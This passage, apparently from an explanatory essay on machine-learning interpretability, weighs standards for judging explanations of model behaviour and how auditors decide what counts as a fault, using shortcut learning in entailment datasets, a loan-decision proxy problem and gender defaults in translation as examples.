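No method meets all three standards. The researchers assigned the ratings by judgement rather than experiment, and some are open to dispute. The "No" for sparse autoencoders fits the findings of Paulo and Belrose but seems too harsh for the half of GPT-2's features that reappeared almost every time. The table also leaves out activation patching, which tests causes directly.

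The standards may be more useful for judging individual claims. The claim that the horse classifier relied on a copyright tag was falsifiable and predictive, because it implied what would happen when the researchers erased the tag or pasted it onto a car. In the CHIVE experiments, descriptions of activations did not help a predictor foresee the effects of prompt edits, so they did badly on the third standard.

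### Deciding what counts as a fault

Even an explanation that met every standard would describe only what the model does. To call that behavior a fault, someone must have decided what the model should do. Sometimes people discover a requirement only after a model has violated it. Lee and colleagues describe datasets for judging whether one sentence follows from another, on which models could often give the right answer after seeing only one of the two sentences. The task requires comparing both, but a model could score well without doing so. Researchers later filtered the data and changed the training to remove the shortcut. A 2022 study then found that models trained on both sentences did not necessarily use the shortcut, so its presence in the data does not prove a fault in the model.

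In other cases, the requirement concerns the reason for an output. A law may forbid a lender from using an applicant's ethnicity. A refusal could then be unlawful even if the applicant would have failed to repay, and no accuracy score would reveal that. An auditor could change the recorded ethnicity and see whether the decision changes. But the model may also use a postcode that is closely associated with ethnicity, and the auditor can't tell from the model's activations whether the law allows that.

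Lee and colleagues reply that explanations can help people work out what they want. Doctors who saw that asthma lowered a patient's predicted risk could add the unwritten requirement that a history of asthma must not delay admission. Similarly, an auditor can test the translation model with sentences about female doctors and male nurses to establish whether the profession determines the gender. The people who commission the model must then decide whether it should use the masculine by default, offer both forms or ask the user.
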